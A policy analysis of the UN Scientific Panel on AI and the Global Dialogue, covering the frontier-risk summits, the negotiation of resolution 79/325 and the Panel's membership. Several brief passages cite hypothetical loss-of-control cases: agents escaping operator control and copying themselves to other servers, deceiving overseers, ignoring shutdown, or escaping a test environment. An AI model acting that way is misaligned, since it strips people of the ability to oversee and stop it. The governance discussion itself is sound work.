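# The United Nations Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue on AI, and whether they can coordinate on frontier risk

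## From the AI summits to the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly, in which every member state has a seat, created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance on 26 August 2025 through resolution 79/325. The Panel's 40 experts serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and publish a yearly scientific assessment of AI. The Panel presents this assessment at the Dialogue, a yearly meeting of up to two days that is open to all governments and to companies, researchers and civil society groups. The two bodies cover all civilian AI, including issues such as schooling, jobs and human rights.

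Very large harms from the most advanced systems are one of many issues in that remit. For a time, governments discussed those harms at a separate series of invitation-only summits, which began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. From 2025 on, they mostly stopped discussing them there. Whether the UN bodies can take up the work on these harms, or would only dilute it by covering every AI issue and every country, depends first on what the work involves.

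### Frontier risk and the six tasks

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, so a model that was at the frontier in 2023 no longer is. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), which governments agreed at the first summit, uses roughly this definition. It covers models that can do a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. It also includes some specialised systems with dangerous abilities, which companies left out of the definition they used in Seoul six months later.

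Frontier risk is the risk of very large harm from these systems. The harm can come from misuse, as when someone uses a model to design a biological weapon or break into a power grid, or from loss of control, when people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The Bletchley signatories wrote of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They saw the problem as urgent partly because nobody fully understood what the models could do, which made the danger hard to predict, and this is still true. They also thought that many AI risks cross borders by nature and call for cooperation between states.

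That cooperation comes down to six tasks.

- Shared assessment: governments work from one account of what frontier systems can do. Health ministries in Kenya and Japan, for example, would read the same evidence on whether current models help an amateur to grow a dangerous virus.
- Danger thresholds: governments agree on the point at which a system needs stronger safeguards or must stay unreleased. A model that can guide a novice through making a nerve agent might be past that point.
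- Testing: a public institute receives a new model before its release and tries to get the nerve-agent instructions out of it.
- Incident notification: a government that learns of a serious failure warns the others. If an AI agent in Singapore slips its operator's controls and copies itself onto servers in Brazil, officials in Brazil hear of it from Singapore within hours.
- Developer commitments: companies promise to limit what they build or release, for instance by cancelling a launch when their safeguards do not work.
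- Verification: outsiders check that states and companies keep their word. Inspectors might visit a data centre to confirm that a developer really halted a training run.

The tasks depend on one another. A test has no pass mark until someone sets a threshold, and without verification others can only trust that a company is keeping its promise.

### What Bletchley and Seoul agreed

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, as did the European Union. They agreed to work on a shared, evidence-based understanding of frontier risks and on risk-based policies in each country, with tools for safety testing. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records two practical projects that came out of the meeting. All the countries present welcomed a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI led by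 Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner. A smaller group agreed that states should test the next generation of models before release.

The UK government (2023) listed the members of that smaller group as the leaders of ten countries and the European Union, together with developers such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. China was not on the list, so even at the high point of summit cooperation, the most practical piece of frontier work went ahead without one of the two leading AI powers.

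Some participants at Bletchley wanted to go much further. Several suggested that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal basis. Others raised the idea that developers should have to prove a model safe before deploying it, with "gates" to pass at certain levels of capability. The participants deferred these ideas to the next summits, in South Korea and France.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union planned to work with companies and researchers to identify thresholds at which a frontier system's risks would be severe without mitigation, according to the texts in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). They hoped to have proposals ready before the French summit. They had in mind a model that gives meaningful help to non-state actors seeking chemical or biological weapons,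 or one that can evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. In *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the UK government presented this as the first agreement between nations to develop shared thresholds for frontier AI. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reported that China sent a delegation to the ministerial meetings but did not join the agreement.

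The same ministers planned to write testing guidelines together and to share evaluation data through their AI safety institutes, the public bodies that several governments were then creating to test models. The commitment on incident notification was much weaker, as ten countries and the European Union said only that their cooperation "may include" monitoring "AI harms and safety incidents".

Companies made the firmest promises in Seoul. Sixteen of them, including the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, whose text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to publish a safety framework before the French summit, including the thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds. The weakness is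 that each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and judges for itself whether it has crossed them. On outside checks, the signatories agreed only to explain how, "if at all", governments and others take part in assessing their models and their compliance.

### What Paris left out

Governments had hoped to have their threshold proposals ready for the next meeting, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. France had renamed the event the AI Action Summit and widened its subject to access, innovation, jobs, energy use and public-interest AI. The final statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published with its signatories, contains no thresholds, no plan for testing and no reference to loss of control. The signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits, "note[d]" the voluntary commitments made there, and promised further work on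 information integrity and transparency.

Fifty-eight states signed, including China, along with the European Union and the African Union Commission. The United States and the United Kingdom declined and gave opposing reasons. US Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had not come to discuss AI safety. GZERO Media's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025) quotes him as saying, "I'm here to talk about AI opportunity". Hallam's *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (2025) reports his warning that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The British government complained that the text did too little. A spokesperson told the BBC that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security". The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reports that Michael Birtwistle of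 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, found it hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with in the statement, and that Downing Street denied following Washington.

The Paris summit disappointed people who worry about frontier risk. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, called it a "missed opportunity", and the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, urged countries not to sign, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. Three Oxford scholars, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, were also disappointed, but for a different reason. In *The Paris AI Summit*, they welcomed the move away from a "safety" rhetoric that they thought had fixated on existential threats. Whether a forum that covers every AI issue looks like a loss or a correction depends on which view of that move one shares.

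The New Delhi summit in February 2026 moved further in the same direction. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), published by the Embassy of India, Belgrade, is about spreading AI's benefits: affordable access, skills, science and energy efficiency. It offers voluntary platforms and, under the heading of secure and trusted AI, recognises "industry-led voluntary measures". The words "frontier", "safety" and "risk" do not occur in it. This time the United States, the United Kingdom and China all endorsed the declaration, which lists 87 countries and two international organisations as endorsers. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported 86 countries and two organisations, and the Indian government later counted 91 endorsers in all. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described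 the week as big on investment and thinner on binding commitments.

| Task | Bletchley and Seoul | Paris and New Delhi declarations | Work elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared assessment | "State of the Science" report | Paris reaffirmed the plan for a UN Panel on AI in general; New Delhi planned no joint assessment | The same project, now the International AI Safety Report |
| Danger thresholds | Joint proposals planned before Paris | No mention | Expert discussion; companies' own frameworks |
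| Testing | Pre-release testing by states; plans for common guidelines | No mention | National safety institutes |
| Incident notification | A possible step for a small group | No mention | A 2024 UN proposal for voluntary sharing |
| Developer commitments | Pledges by 16 companies | A passing note in Paris; "voluntary measures" in New Delhi | Companies' own frameworks |
| Verification | Companies' reports on themselves | No mention | No joint scheme from the summits |

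The summits gave up only part of their work on frontier risk. Governments stopped pursuing danger thresholds and testing jointly at ministerial level. The loss of thresholds was more serious, because ministers had set a date for them and missed it. Shared assessment and developer commitments became less prominent, but the people working on them carried on. An update to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that more companies had joined the Seoul commitments by 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened. Incident notification and verification never had much of a place at the summits, so any UN work on them would go beyond what the summits achieved.

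The UK's AI Security Institute and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, held an expert session on the thresholds as a side event at the Paris summit, with people from the nuclear and aviation industries alongside AI developers. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes the session. Aviation regulators in the United States can require catastrophic failures to be rarer than one in a billion flight hours. The participants doubted that anyone could yet set such a number for frontier AI, which is new, changes constantly and has little accident history. Some objected that the nuclear industry was also new when it began to discuss thresholds. The participants did see developers converging on similar categories of danger: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and autonomy. But the organisers came away with open questions, including what anybody should do when a system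 crosses a threshold. Ministers in Seoul had given themselves nine months to start working on that question.

### The separate route through the United Nations

The UN bodies originated separately from the summits. On 26 October 2023, six days before the Bletchley summit opened, UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened a High-level Advisory Body on AI for twelve months. It had 39 members from 33 countries, according to the United Nations' web page for *Governing AI for Humanity*. Participants at Bletchley welcomed the body's potential role, and the leaders at Seoul wrote that they looked forward to its final report.

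That report, the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), starts from a complaint that many countries are left out of international AI governance. The advisory body looked at seven AI initiatives outside the UN, including the Bletchley and Seoul declarations. Seven rich countries belonged to all of them: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Another 118 countries belonged to none, including 48 of the 54 states in the UN's African group and 44 of the 54 in its Asia-Pacific group. The advisory body argued for including them mainly on grounds of fairness, but also for safety. It thought rules had to be global to prevent a "race to the bottom" and to deal with incidents whose causes and effects lie in different countries.

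The advisory body made seven recommendations, from a global fund for AI to an AI office in the UN Secretariat. Two of them became the Panel and the Dialogue. The members modelled the scientific panel partly on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate research for governments. They wanted it to publish a yearly report on AI's capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties, quarterly digests on how AI could serve development, and extra reports when new risks emerged. The policy dialogue would meet twice a year, perhaps once on opportunities and once on risks. Governments could use it to voluntarily share information about significant AI incidents that had overwhelmed their own agencies.

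The UN plan therefore included shared assessment and a light form of incident notification from the start. The members knowingly left out verification. During their consultations they had heard from people who feared human extinction, but they chose to concentrate on near-term opportunities and risks. They wrote that if the risks became more acute, the world might need institutions with "harder functions", including monitoring, verification and enforcement, but they did not recommend creating one.

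Governments acted on the report within days. On 22 September 2024, at the Summit of the Future in New York, the General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation, as an annex to its Pact for the Future. In paragraph 56 of the Compact, which the ITU reproduces in *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence*, member states committed to establish the Panel "within the United Nations" and to initiate the Dialogue.

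Governments agreed to create the Panel and the Dialogue more than four months before the Paris summit, when the Seoul ministers still expected to have threshold proposals ready for Paris. They therefore did not design the two bodies to replace the summit agenda, which had not yet lapsed. In the Paris statement, which omitted thresholds and testing, the signatories reaffirmed their commitment to both bodies. The UN presents the Panel as a complement to other initiatives and, in its *FAQ*, denies any aim to replace or duplicate national and regional work.

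The Compact left the details open, so timing does not settle everything. Costa Rica and Spain, which led the negotiations, issued their first outline on 28 February 2025, seventeen days after the Paris summit closed. Four revised drafts followed before the Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 in August, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel* (2025). The diplomats who wrote the terms of the Panel and the Dialogue therefore knew what the summits had just dropped, and could have included it during the six months that followed.

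### What the General Assembly can do

The General Assembly has 193 members with one vote each, so Rwanda's vote counts as much as the United States'. According to the United Nations' *Functions and powers of the General Assembly*, a simple majority decides most questions, but designated important ones, such as recommendations on peace and security, need two thirds. Unlike at the AI summits, no host chooses whom to invite. This is the UN's main attraction for the 118 countries outside every initiative in the advisory body's sample.

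Under Article 10 of the UN Charter, the General Assembly "may make recommendations" to member states. Its resolutions do not bind them, whereas the Security Council can issue resolutions that do, according to a guide to the Assembly by UNA-UK, a British association that supports the UN. If every country except the United States and China voted to have all frontier models tested before release, the vote would leave most of the leading developers as free as before, and it would give inspectors no right to enter a laboratory. It might still embarrass the two governments, and Assembly resolutions have sometimes moved states to act (UNA-UK gives the Sustainable Development Goals as an example).

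The Assembly has real power over the UN's own affairs. It approves the budget, and Article 22 of the Charter allows it to create whatever subsidiary organs it needs. It can therefore found a scientific panel and call a yearly meeting without any AI company's consent.

In practice, the Assembly adopts most resolutions by consensus. Diplomats negotiate the text in informal consultations until no government insists on a vote. This gives a reluctant government more influence over the wording than its single vote would, because the others will often soften a phrase to keep it from objecting. The Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus.

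## What the 2025 resolution allows and rules out

The resolution that the UN General Assembly adopted, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), is four pages long. Three of its twelve numbered paragraphs set up the Panel, five set up the Dialogue, and the other four deal with staff, money, AI skills in developing countries and a review in 2027. Diplomats negotiated the text for eight months, during which they added or removed some of the phrases that bear most on frontier risk.

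### What the Panel may write

Under paragraph 1, the Panel reviews existing research on the "opportunities, risks and impacts" of AI and issues scientific assessments in the form of one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, "including thematic briefs as it deems necessary". On a strict reading, the briefs could be just chapters of the yearly report, but the Panel treats them as separate publications. In its first publication, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), it plans to issue them "in addition to the annual report", on pressing issues as they arise. This matters for frontier risk because a brief lets the Panel respond in writing to a new danger without waiting for the next Dialogue or needing any government to approve the subject or the date.

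"Non-prescriptive" means that the Panel reports findings and leaves decisions to governments. It may report that no known method reliably stops an AI agent from ignoring an instruction to shut down, but it may not recommend that governments ban such agents until one exists. This limit is not firm, though. The Panel's first report calls structured talks between frontier developers, governments and scientists "critical", and a UN platform "one promising option" for holding them, which is close to advice. Maria Ressa, a journalist and one of the Panel's two Co-Chairs, went further when she briefed the Assembly in June 2026. According to UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), an automatic transcript, she said that the window to act was open and that the Panel was asking governments to act.

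The word "risks" occurs once in the resolution. The Assembly did not list the risks it meant or set a threshold of severity, so apart from the military limit the Panel may write about anything from biased hiring software to human extinction. The terms "frontier", "catastrophic" and "loss of control" do not appear in the resolution, but the Panel still warned of "catastrophic outcomes" in its first report. Nothing obliges it to give such warnings, and a Panel with different members could fill a report with jobs, schools and minority languages and still meet its terms of reference.

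Earlier drafts would have given the Panel more of a duty to look for risks and warn of them. The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), Costa Rica and Spain's first outline, proposed that the Panel regularly assess AI's capabilities as well as its risks, scan the horizon and offer "early warnings" on fast-moving technologies. The zero draft, the first full version, still included "capabilities" in March, but the word was gone by mid-May. The adopted text mentions neither horizon scanning nor early warning. The United Nations nevertheless describes the Panel in its FAQ as an "early-warning system". The Panel can choose to play that role, since it is hard to assess a model's risks without examining its capabilities, but the resolution does not require it to keep looking for new risks.

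The restriction to existing research is tighter. The zero draft had used the vaguer phrase "undertaking analysis". The International Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objected and asked for a clear statement that the Panel would conduct no new research and only distil what others had found (ICC, 2025). The next draft referred to "existing research", though the lobby's comment may not have been the reason. The Panel therefore has no mandate to test a new model for dangerous abilities. If nobody has published such a test, the Panel can only report the gap.

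### How much say governments have

Governments argued hardest about their own influence over the scientists. Tony Oweke, who represented the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of 134 developing countries that negotiates together at the UN, describes the dispute in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. His bloc wanted governments to have a loose link to the Panel, to give administrative guidance, and a larger part in nominating its experts. Rich countries "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence. Both sides agreed that the Panel needed protection from big technology companies.

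The negotiators tried several designs. In the zero draft, the Secretary-General would appoint a committee of 20 experts to run the work, and the General Assembly would elect a second committee of 40 advisers, with seats shared equally among the UN's regional groups. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025) summarises the first revision, which merged the two committees into one Panel of 40 and let an Independent Appointment Committee choose the members. The revision also added a "Plenary on AI", a standing body of governments that would meet twice a year to discuss the Panel's work and give it input.

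Both inventions disappeared in the second revision. *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), a commentary by the human rights group Global Partners Digital (GPD), complained that in this draft states had taken over the appointments and reduced the role of civil society. It also reported that the Group of 77 and China would not support the draft because they wanted more help for developing countries and a leading role for governments. The UN published this revision and the next two under the same title, *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning*, labelled rev2, rev3 and rev4.

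| Provision | Rev2 (4 June 2025) | Rev3 (24 June) | Rev4 (17 July) | Adopted text (26 August) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel size | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Appointment | Assembly appoints from the Secretary-General's "closed list"; nominations by states and others count | Same, without the word "closed" | State nominations no longer mentioned | State nominations count again |
| Limits on membership | None | Two per nationality; no UN staff | Two per affiliation; no UN staff | Two per nationality or affiliation; no UN staff |
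| Disclosure of conflicts of interest | Encouraged | Required | Required | Required |
| Updates to the Assembly | One a year | Up to two a year | Up to two a year | Up to two a year |
| Military AI | "Non-military" describes only the Compact | Outside the resolution | Outside the resolution and both bodies' activities | As in rev4 |
| Donations | Voluntary | Voluntary and public | Voluntary and public | Voluntary and public |
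| Later text on AI governance | A chapter in the 2027 review | A separate resolution | A negotiated declaration | "Common understandings" |

Costa Rica and Spain meant rev4 to be final. On 17 July the Costa Rican ambassador, Chan Valverde (2025), and her Spanish colleague put it under a "silence procedure", which meant it would count as agreed unless a delegation objected by 1 p.m. the next day. The adopted text differs from rev4 in several places, so the negotiators must have reopened it.

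A late change restored the weight of state nominations. Developing countries had pressed for this, and the Group of 77 (2025) listed "meaningful participation in nomination processes" among its core priorities on the day of adoption. The European Union could also be satisfied, because no government committee oversaw the scientists. Its speaker stressed the Panel's scientific independence, according to the UN's meeting record, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. That same morning, the United States demanded a vote on another text, about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, and cast the only vote against it. It let the AI resolution pass without a vote, although it objected to the Panel the following February.

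Governments' right to hear from the Panel's Co-Chairs up to twice a year and give their views is all that remains of the Plenary on AI. At the first such session, on 19 June 2026, each country had three minutes and each bloc five before the microphone cut off. Governments can criticise a finding there, but they have no vote on it. At the UN's climate panel, by contrast, governments decide the procedures, review drafts and approve the summaries for policymakers, and an assessment takes six to seven years, as Oweke points out. A report on frontier AI that took that long would describe models no longer in use.

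The Panel works quickly, but its work gets less review as a result. It also started without rules of procedure. Governments could not agree on detailed working principles, so they adopted what Oweke calls a "vague resolution out of political expediency". The scientists therefore have to write their own rules, for instance on how to review a draft or settle a disagreement among members.

### The purpose of the Dialogue

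Paragraph 4 establishes the Dialogue as a platform to discuss international cooperation, share lessons and hold open discussions on AI governance. It also gives these discussions an aim: enabling AI to contribute to the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets on matters such as poverty, health and education, and closing digital divides within and between countries. Seven subjects follow:

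- safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems
- gaps in capacity, meaning a country's skills, computing power and access to AI
- AI's social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications
- compatibility between different countries' approaches to governance
- human rights
- transparency, accountability and "robust human oversight"
- open-source software, open data and open AI models

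Safety comes first on the list, but the order is a poor guide to how much effort negotiators put into each item. The clause on safe AI is ten words long, and no delegation got it expanded between rev2 and the adopted text. The clause on capacity grew from two words in rev2 to 41 in the final version, which covers access to AI applications and high-performance computing in developing countries. Negotiators also added a paragraph on capacity-building, now paragraph 9. The pressure came from the Group of 77 and China, which had refused to support rev2 and whose first priority was capacity-building. The additions appeared in rev3, a week after GPD reported their refusal.

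A government that wants to discuss frontier risk can still do so under at least two of the seven headings. A model that helps make a virus is plainly not "safe", and an agent its operators cannot stop is a failure of "robust human oversight". The President of the General Assembly appoints two Co-Chairs for each Dialogue, and they choose the main topics. Paragraph 4 would not prevent them from putting dangerous capabilities at the top of the programme, but another pair could leave the subject out next year.

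The Dialogue has only two days for a plenary meeting, speeches by senior officials, the Panel's presentation and the thematic discussions. The Assembly scheduled the first full meeting alongside AI for Good, a summit run by the UN's telecommunications agency in Geneva, and the 2027 meeting alongside a New York forum on science and technology for the Sustainable Development Goals. Many people attending those events will have come to discuss development.

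Each Dialogue ends with a non-binding Co-Chairs' summary. The ICC had welcomed non-binding results because delegates could exchange experience instead of negotiating wording, whereas the Group of 77 wanted "a clear outcome". The compromise, in paragraph 8, provides for a further text in 2027. CADE notes that the plan in the rev3 draft for a separate Assembly resolution on AI governance was contentious. Rev4 replaced it with a declaration for governments to negotiate. Under the adopted text, the Co-Chairs of the second Dialogue only hold consultations "to agree on common understandings" about priorities.

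### The military limit

Negotiators widened the exclusion of military AI over six weeks in the summer of 2025. In rev2, the phrase "non-military domain" only described the commitments in the Global Digital Compact. In rev3, they wrote that the resolution "does not touch the development or use" of AI for military purposes. In rev4, they extended the limit to the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue, and the Assembly kept that wording. Neither Oweke nor GPD names a government that asked for the change. Governments already discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, so some may have wanted to keep the two subjects apart.

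The resolution's restriction to non-military matters appears only in the preamble, after the words "bearing in mind", and not in any of the twelve numbered paragraphs. The Panel has applied it strictly, although preambles usually give background and it could have treated the clause as loose guidance. Its first report leaves out military applications and lethal autonomous weapons, and places risks from the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies outside the mandate "to the extent that they concern military domain".

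On this reading, much of frontier risk stays inside the mandate. The same report discusses chemical and biological misuse by non-state actors, so the Panel can study whether a chatbot would help a terrorist cell grow a pathogen, but not how an army's weapons laboratory would use the chatbot for the same pathogen. The resolution does not settle whether the Panel can study cases that involve both non-state and military actors, such as a criminal gang that breaks into hospitals on behalf of a military intelligence service.

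GPD had warned in June that the limit might exclude many "dual-use" systems, which serve both civilian and military ends. That risk now looks smaller, because the exclusion refers to AI "for military purposes", which depends on how a system is used. A general-purpose model does not become a weapon just because a defence ministry buys access to it. If researchers show that a model can plan an attack on a power grid, the Panel can report the result without discussing military use, even though the finding is just as useful to armed forces.

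The loss is greater where the military setting itself creates the danger. The Panel may examine a case in which a company's programming agent copies itself onto outside servers, but not one in which a similar agent escapes control inside an air-defence network, although the second failure could kill far more people. The limit also makes it hard for the Panel to discuss why governments might rush. If two governments skipped safety tests because each feared that the other's army would get better AI first, the Panel could describe the missing tests, but explaining the rivalry would take it into military matters, which the Assembly excluded.

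### Money and staff

In paragraph 10 of the resolution, the Assembly asks the Secretary-General to provide staff support for the Panel "within existing resources and mandates", which in UN usage means no new money from the UN budget. In paragraph 11, it encourages states, companies, financial institutions and foundations to make voluntary contributions, which must be public. An AI developer may therefore help pay for a Panel that assesses its products.

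No AI company is on the first list of donors. In its report, the Panel thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic foundation, for contributions in money and in kind. It says it could not have done its work without them, but gives no amounts. The members met in person in Madrid for three days in April, and Yoshua Bengio, the Panel's other Co-Chair, told the Assembly at the June briefing that they had settled the report's structure and scope there. He wanted more such meetings and asked states to keep funding them, according to UN Transcripts.

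Governments were also wary of the UN's own agencies, which compete for mandates and shrinking donations. The zero draft named three bodies to support the Panel: the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, the telecommunications agency ITU, and UNESCO, which deals with education and culture. Oweke recalls that member states did not want to put the Office in charge. The adopted text names only a working group of all the UN agencies that deal with AI. The Office nevertheless coordinates the secretariat, which includes members from ITU and UNESCO. The Panel has three people to help with editing and drafting, a small staff for following a field in which important results appear every week. They are on loan from the United Nations University and answer to the Panel on content.

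### The missing powers

Neither the Panel nor the Dialogue can make or enforce rules. The United Nations says so in its FAQ and adds that the Panel will not prescribe policy.

For frontier risk, the Panel's lack of access to information may be the more serious gap. The resolution gives the Panel no right to examine a model and does not require companies or governments to answer its questions. Its members may "consult informally with external experts", such as an engineer at OpenAI, but those experts can decline to talk. What members learn about the most advanced systems depends largely on what developers publish. The sources of the first report include Anthropic's own technical account of its model Claude Mythos Preview and the safety frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote for themselves. If a company discovered that an unreleased model had escaped its test environment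 and did not disclose this, the Panel would have no official way of finding out.

Assembly resolutions are not binding, so stronger wording would not have solved all of this. But the Assembly could have invited developers to share test results with the Panel, or asked governments to report serious AI incidents to it voluntarily. The resolution does neither, although the UN's advisory body had proposed a year earlier that governments use the policy dialogue to share incidents voluntarily. The closest wording is "share best practices and lessons learned" in paragraph 4, which allows a minister to describe an accident to the Dialogue, but possibly months after it happened.

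Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025), published three weeks after the Assembly adopted the resolution, described the new arrangements as "mostly powerless" but capable of setting important agendas if governments implemented them well. Their lack of power follows from the resolution's text. Whether they can set important agendas depends heavily on the Panel, because the resolution lets the Panel's 40 members decide which risks to write about, how to weigh the evidence and when to publish a brief.

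## How the 40 experts were chosen and how independent they are

The Panel's treatment of frontier risk depends on who its 40 members are and who can put pressure on them. The General Assembly set the broad criteria for choosing them, and UN officials drew up the list.

### From an open call to a list of names

Anyone outside the UN system could apply during an open call from 25 September to 31 October 2025. The United Nations received more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, and about one applicant in 65 got a seat. The UN General Assembly had asked first for "outstanding expertise" in AI and related fields, and then for a mix of disciplines, regions and genders. It also wanted candidates from countries at different levels of technological development, and told the Secretary-General to give "due consideration" to nominations by governments. No more than two members could share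 a nationality or an affiliation.

ITU, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed the candidates. Secretary-General António Guterres called this review independent, according to Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact*, although all three bodies now also supply staff to the Panel's secretariat. On 4 February 2026, Guterres and his technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, announced a list of 19 women and 21 men. Gill told journalists that the candidates were chosen for their globally recognised expertise, with geography and gender also playing a part, as Global Issues' *AI ‘moving at the speed of light’ warns Guterres* (2026) reports. The UN does not explain in its FAQ how the reviewers weighed scientific strength against regional representation, or how much a government's nomination helped.

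The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, distrusted the criteria themselves. In *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance*, it asked whether the UN wanted the best possible research or a way to distribute AI's benefits in line with its development goals. It also pointed out that members are unpaid, which may keep out scientists in poorer countries who are already short of resources.

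The UN could probably find good scientists in every region among 2,600 candidates. The nationality limit is a bigger problem, especially for frontier risk, because companies in the United States and China build almost all the leading models. Those two countries have four seats between them, regardless of how many of the best-informed candidates came from there.

### The vote of 12 February 2026

The Assembly would normally have appointed the members without a vote, but the United States demanded a recorded vote. The Assembly approved the whole list by 117 votes to 2. Russia, China and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote.

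The US delegate, Lauren Lovelace, objected that the Panel and the Dialogue were a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", as quoted in the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She wanted the UN to stick to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to "regulate or stifle" a technology that would decide economic and strategic competition. Associated Press also reports that the United States would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and that it was concerned about the "nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the Panel.

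Only the last of these complaints is about the selection, and it has some merit because the UN has said so little about how its reviewers made their decisions. The others would apply to any 40 experts. A more open procedure might have removed one of the American objections, but it would hardly have changed how the United States voted.

Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to one member, Andrei Neznamov, whom Russia had nominated. Its delegate saw a potential conflict of interest in his links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. Neznamov is a managing director at Sberbank and chairs Russia's national AI ethics commission. Because the Assembly voted on the list as a whole, Ukraine could not reject him without withholding support from the other 39. Neither Paraguay nor Tunisia explained its position in the UN's record of the meeting.

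### Who the members are

At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, the members elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa as Co-Chairs. The resolution requires one Co-Chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. Bengio, a Canadian, is the world's most cited computer scientist. Ressa, from the Philippines, co-founded the news site Rappler and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021.

The United Nations' *Panel Members* gives each member's nationality and a short biography. The 40 seats break down by UN regional group as follows.

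| Regional group | Members | Nationalities |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 15 | Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada, Finland, France, Germany (2), Israel, Italy, Spain, Türkiye, United Kingdom, United States (2) |
| Asia-Pacific | 10 | China (2), India, Iran, Japan, Pakistan, Philippines, Singapore, South Korea, United Arab Emirates |
| Africa | 8 | Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde, Egypt, Ethiopia, Nigeria, Senegal, South Africa, Uganda |
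| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | Brazil, Chile, Mexico, Saint Kitts and Nevis |
| Eastern Europe | 3 | Latvia, Poland, Russia |

This spread is much wider than at any frontier laboratory, and wider than in the seven initiatives that the UN's advisory body examined in 2024. But nationality makes the Panel look somewhat more dispersed than it is. Four of the eight African members hold university posts in Luxembourg, Switzerland, Canada and the United States. Besides the two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, six other members have posts at American universities.

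About 28 of the 40 experts are mainly academics. Seven work mainly for companies, and the other five come from public research bodies, a health non-profit and journalism. Four of the seven company employees work for large American technology firms: Joëlle Barral at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel at Meta, Girmaw Abebe Tadesse at Microsoft and Silvio Savarese at Salesforce. That is as many seats as Latin America and the Caribbean has. The limit on affiliations applies to each company separately, so it does not cap the industry's total. No member works for OpenAI or Anthropic. One of the two Chinese members, Jian Wang, founded Alibaba Cloud but now directs Zhejiang Lab.

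Only three members specialise in frontier safety, and that is a generous count based on their biographies. Bengio is co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI. Nickel leads research on the alignment of frontier AI, which means getting advanced systems to pursue the goals people intend. Qinghua Lu, of the Australian science agency CSIRO, contributes to national and international safety efforts, although her main field is AI engineering. Several others work on related subjects, such as robust machine learning or "responsible AI". The rest work in fields that include children's rights online, digital health, quantum computing and space radiation.

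The biographies are a few lines long, so the count may miss someone. Bengio's, for example, omits that he chairs the International AI Safety Report. But even if the true number is five or six, a small group has to do the Panel's work on dangerous capabilities and loss of control, and at least one of them is paid by a company whose models the Panel assesses.

### What members and donors must disclose

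Every candidate had to disclose financial, professional or personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep these disclosures up to date. The Assembly did not say who should read them, whether the public may see them, or when a member should stay out of a discussion.

The members are also "experts on mission", a UN legal status. Each has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source, according to the first report by the United Nations. This rules out Meta telling Nickel what to write, but it does not address subtler influence, such as a researcher trusting a company's safety tests because she knows and respects the colleagues who ran them.

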